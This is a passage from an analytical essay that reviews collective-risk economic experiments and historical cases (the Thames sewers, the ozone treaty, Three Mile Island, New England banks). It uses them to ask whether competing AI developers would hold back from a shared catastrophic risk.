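Groups showed more restraint when the danger was greater. With a 10 per cent chance of loss, giving nothing was the sensible choice, and no group reached the target. With a 90 per cent chance, reaching the target was worth five times as much as giving nothing, yet half the groups still failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most of the groups that failed missed the target narrowly. A narrow miss is the worst result, because the players pay almost the full cost of prevention and then probably lose the rest of their money.

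The target explains part of this failure. Nobody can raise 120 euros alone, so a player who expects the others to give too little does best to give nothing. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version and also ran games in which the six players started with amounts ranging from 20 to 60 euros. The poorer players contributed more than their share.

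Wealth affects cooperation more when the rich are also safer. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West (2013) gave some players more money than others and made the poorer players more likely to lose their money. Cooperation collapsed because the rich contributed a smaller proportion of their money when they were less at risk. Players who doubted climate change in real life also cooperated less. Both results match the formula for a selfish producer, in which low relative exposure and low perceived probability have the same effect. An AI developer who expects to survive the most likely catastrophes would be in the position of the rich players.

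In an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), groups usually avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to raise, but failed when they knew only a range for the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several such experiments and concludes that an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe "all but guaranteed". People still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

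Uncertainty about the target can turn Milinski's game from a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose players lose all their remaining money if the group misses its target. If the target is known to be 120 euros and the group has raised 118, a player who adds the last 2 euros saves the 20 she has left. If the target is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 160 euros, each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by only 1.25 percentage points. That is worth about 25 cents to a player with 20 euros left and 1.50 euros to the whole group, but she pays the full euro herself.

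Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become catastrophic, or whether there is a single such level. On this evidence, developers who agree a danger exists may still each do a little less than is needed to avoid it.

*Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* describes an experiment in which players started with unequal amounts and had a 50 per cent chance of loss if they failed. Inequality made success less likely, but groups whose members could announce their intended contributions succeeded far more often. The announcements were not binding, but they probably helped because each player mainly needed to know what the others would do.

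The players in these games faced one possible disaster, at the end. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two Spanish experiments, run in 2018 and 2020, in which players faced a possible loss every day for 28 days. Each day, groups of six had to contribute 300 of their 600 points or risk losing that day's earnings. In the 2018 experiment, a higher risk strengthened the players' shared sense that everyone ought to contribute. The players' situation was closer to that of the nuclear companies after Three Mile Island than to facing extinction, since a group that failed one day could do better the next.

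None of these games offered a prize for finishing first. The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han did, but players who took risks endangered only themselves. Neither design combines a prize for the winner with a danger to everybody, which is what AI developers face.

### The conditions for restraint, and whether AI meets them

The cases and the games suggest several conditions that make people more likely to hold back from a danger they share. The last column describes AI's position at the end of 2026.

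| Condition | Where it held | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The people in charge believe the harm will reach them | Parliament in 1858 | Some say so |
| Damage shows before it is too late to act | The Thames, the ozone hole, Three Mile Island | Yes for some accidents, perhaps not for loss of control |
| Holding back costs little compared with the danger | Sewers, CFCs | No, if it means losing the race |
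| People's stakes add to their losses more than to their gains | New England's bank presidents | Not for shareholders |
| Everyone knows where the danger begins | The games with a fixed target | No |
| Some authority can punish those who go ahead | London, the ozone treaty, American reactors | Only within some countries |
| Care does not hand victory to a rival | American electricity companies | No |

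Cost seems to matter most. The three historical hazards that people brought under control were all cheap to control compared with the harm they threatened. The Montreal treaty's expected benefits to the United States were about 170 times its costs. Britain stopped resisting once the cost to its main producer fell, although the danger to British skin had not changed.

An AI company would lose far less by slowing down with its competitors than by slowing down alone, so a common rule would make restraint easier, as substitutes did for DuPont, though to a lesser extent.

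How soon a harm will come seems to matter less than one might expect. Most of the skin cancers that worried American officials were decades or even a century away, while London had not built a sewer though cholera killed residents every few years. But the ozone threat was easy to picture, because by 1985 scientists had measured a 40 per cent loss of ozone over Antarctica and people could imagine losing the ozone above their own heads. Sunstein also thinks it helped that everyone already feared skin cancer.

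A rogue AI is harder to picture without thinking of a film. The break-ins of 2026 gave people a real example, but nobody died or fell ill. A warning that frightens voters may also do more than one that frightens developers. American consumers and senators pushed for action on CFCs well before the manufacturers accepted it, and no chief executive needed to fear for his own health.

AI differs most from the earlier cases in the authority to enforce rules between countries. A national government can impose a rule on the companies in its territory, as the British Parliament did on London. For rules between governments, the ozone treaty is the better precedent. Its members could threaten trade sanctions because CFCs came in products that customs officers could stop at a border, whereas an AI model can cross a border as a file.

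### How far the comparisons can go

Milinski's result for a 90 per cent risk comes from ten groups. If five out of ten succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The general findings are more reliable, because several teams using different designs found that cooperation is harder when the threshold is uncertain or when wealth buys safety.

Some differences between the students and AI developers suggest that developers would cooperate more than the students did, and others suggest they would cooperate less. The students risked 40 euros they had just been given, and people may be more careful with their lives. They were also strangers and in most versions couldn't talk to one another, whereas the heads of AI companies know one another and can meet whenever they like. On the other hand, the students had no investors to answer to, knew the exact probability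 of disaster, and couldn't make a fortune by defecting.

Experiments with individuals also can't measure how hard it is for a company to change a decision. The students could change their minds in a minute, but an AI company that wants to slow down has to persuade its board, its investors and the employees who hold its shares, and these people may disagree about the danger.

The historical cases have a different weakness. People remember them because they were dramatic or ended well, and a random sample of shared dangers would probably include more failures. The American banking evidence is less open to this objection, since Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked at nearly every large bank, and Koudijs and colleagues compared careful and careless banks from the same period. But the New England banks were small, and their uninsured depositors had good reason to watch the president. Most potential victims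 of a modern AI company can't watch it, and they have no deposits to withdraw.

These cases are also limited in scale. Their worst losses were enormous for the people involved but survivable for humanity. Only the atmosphere case concerned extinction, and that danger turned out not to exist. If people had ever risked extinction and lost, nobody would be here to record it, so the absence of such a disaster from history is weak evidence of how willing people are to run the risk.
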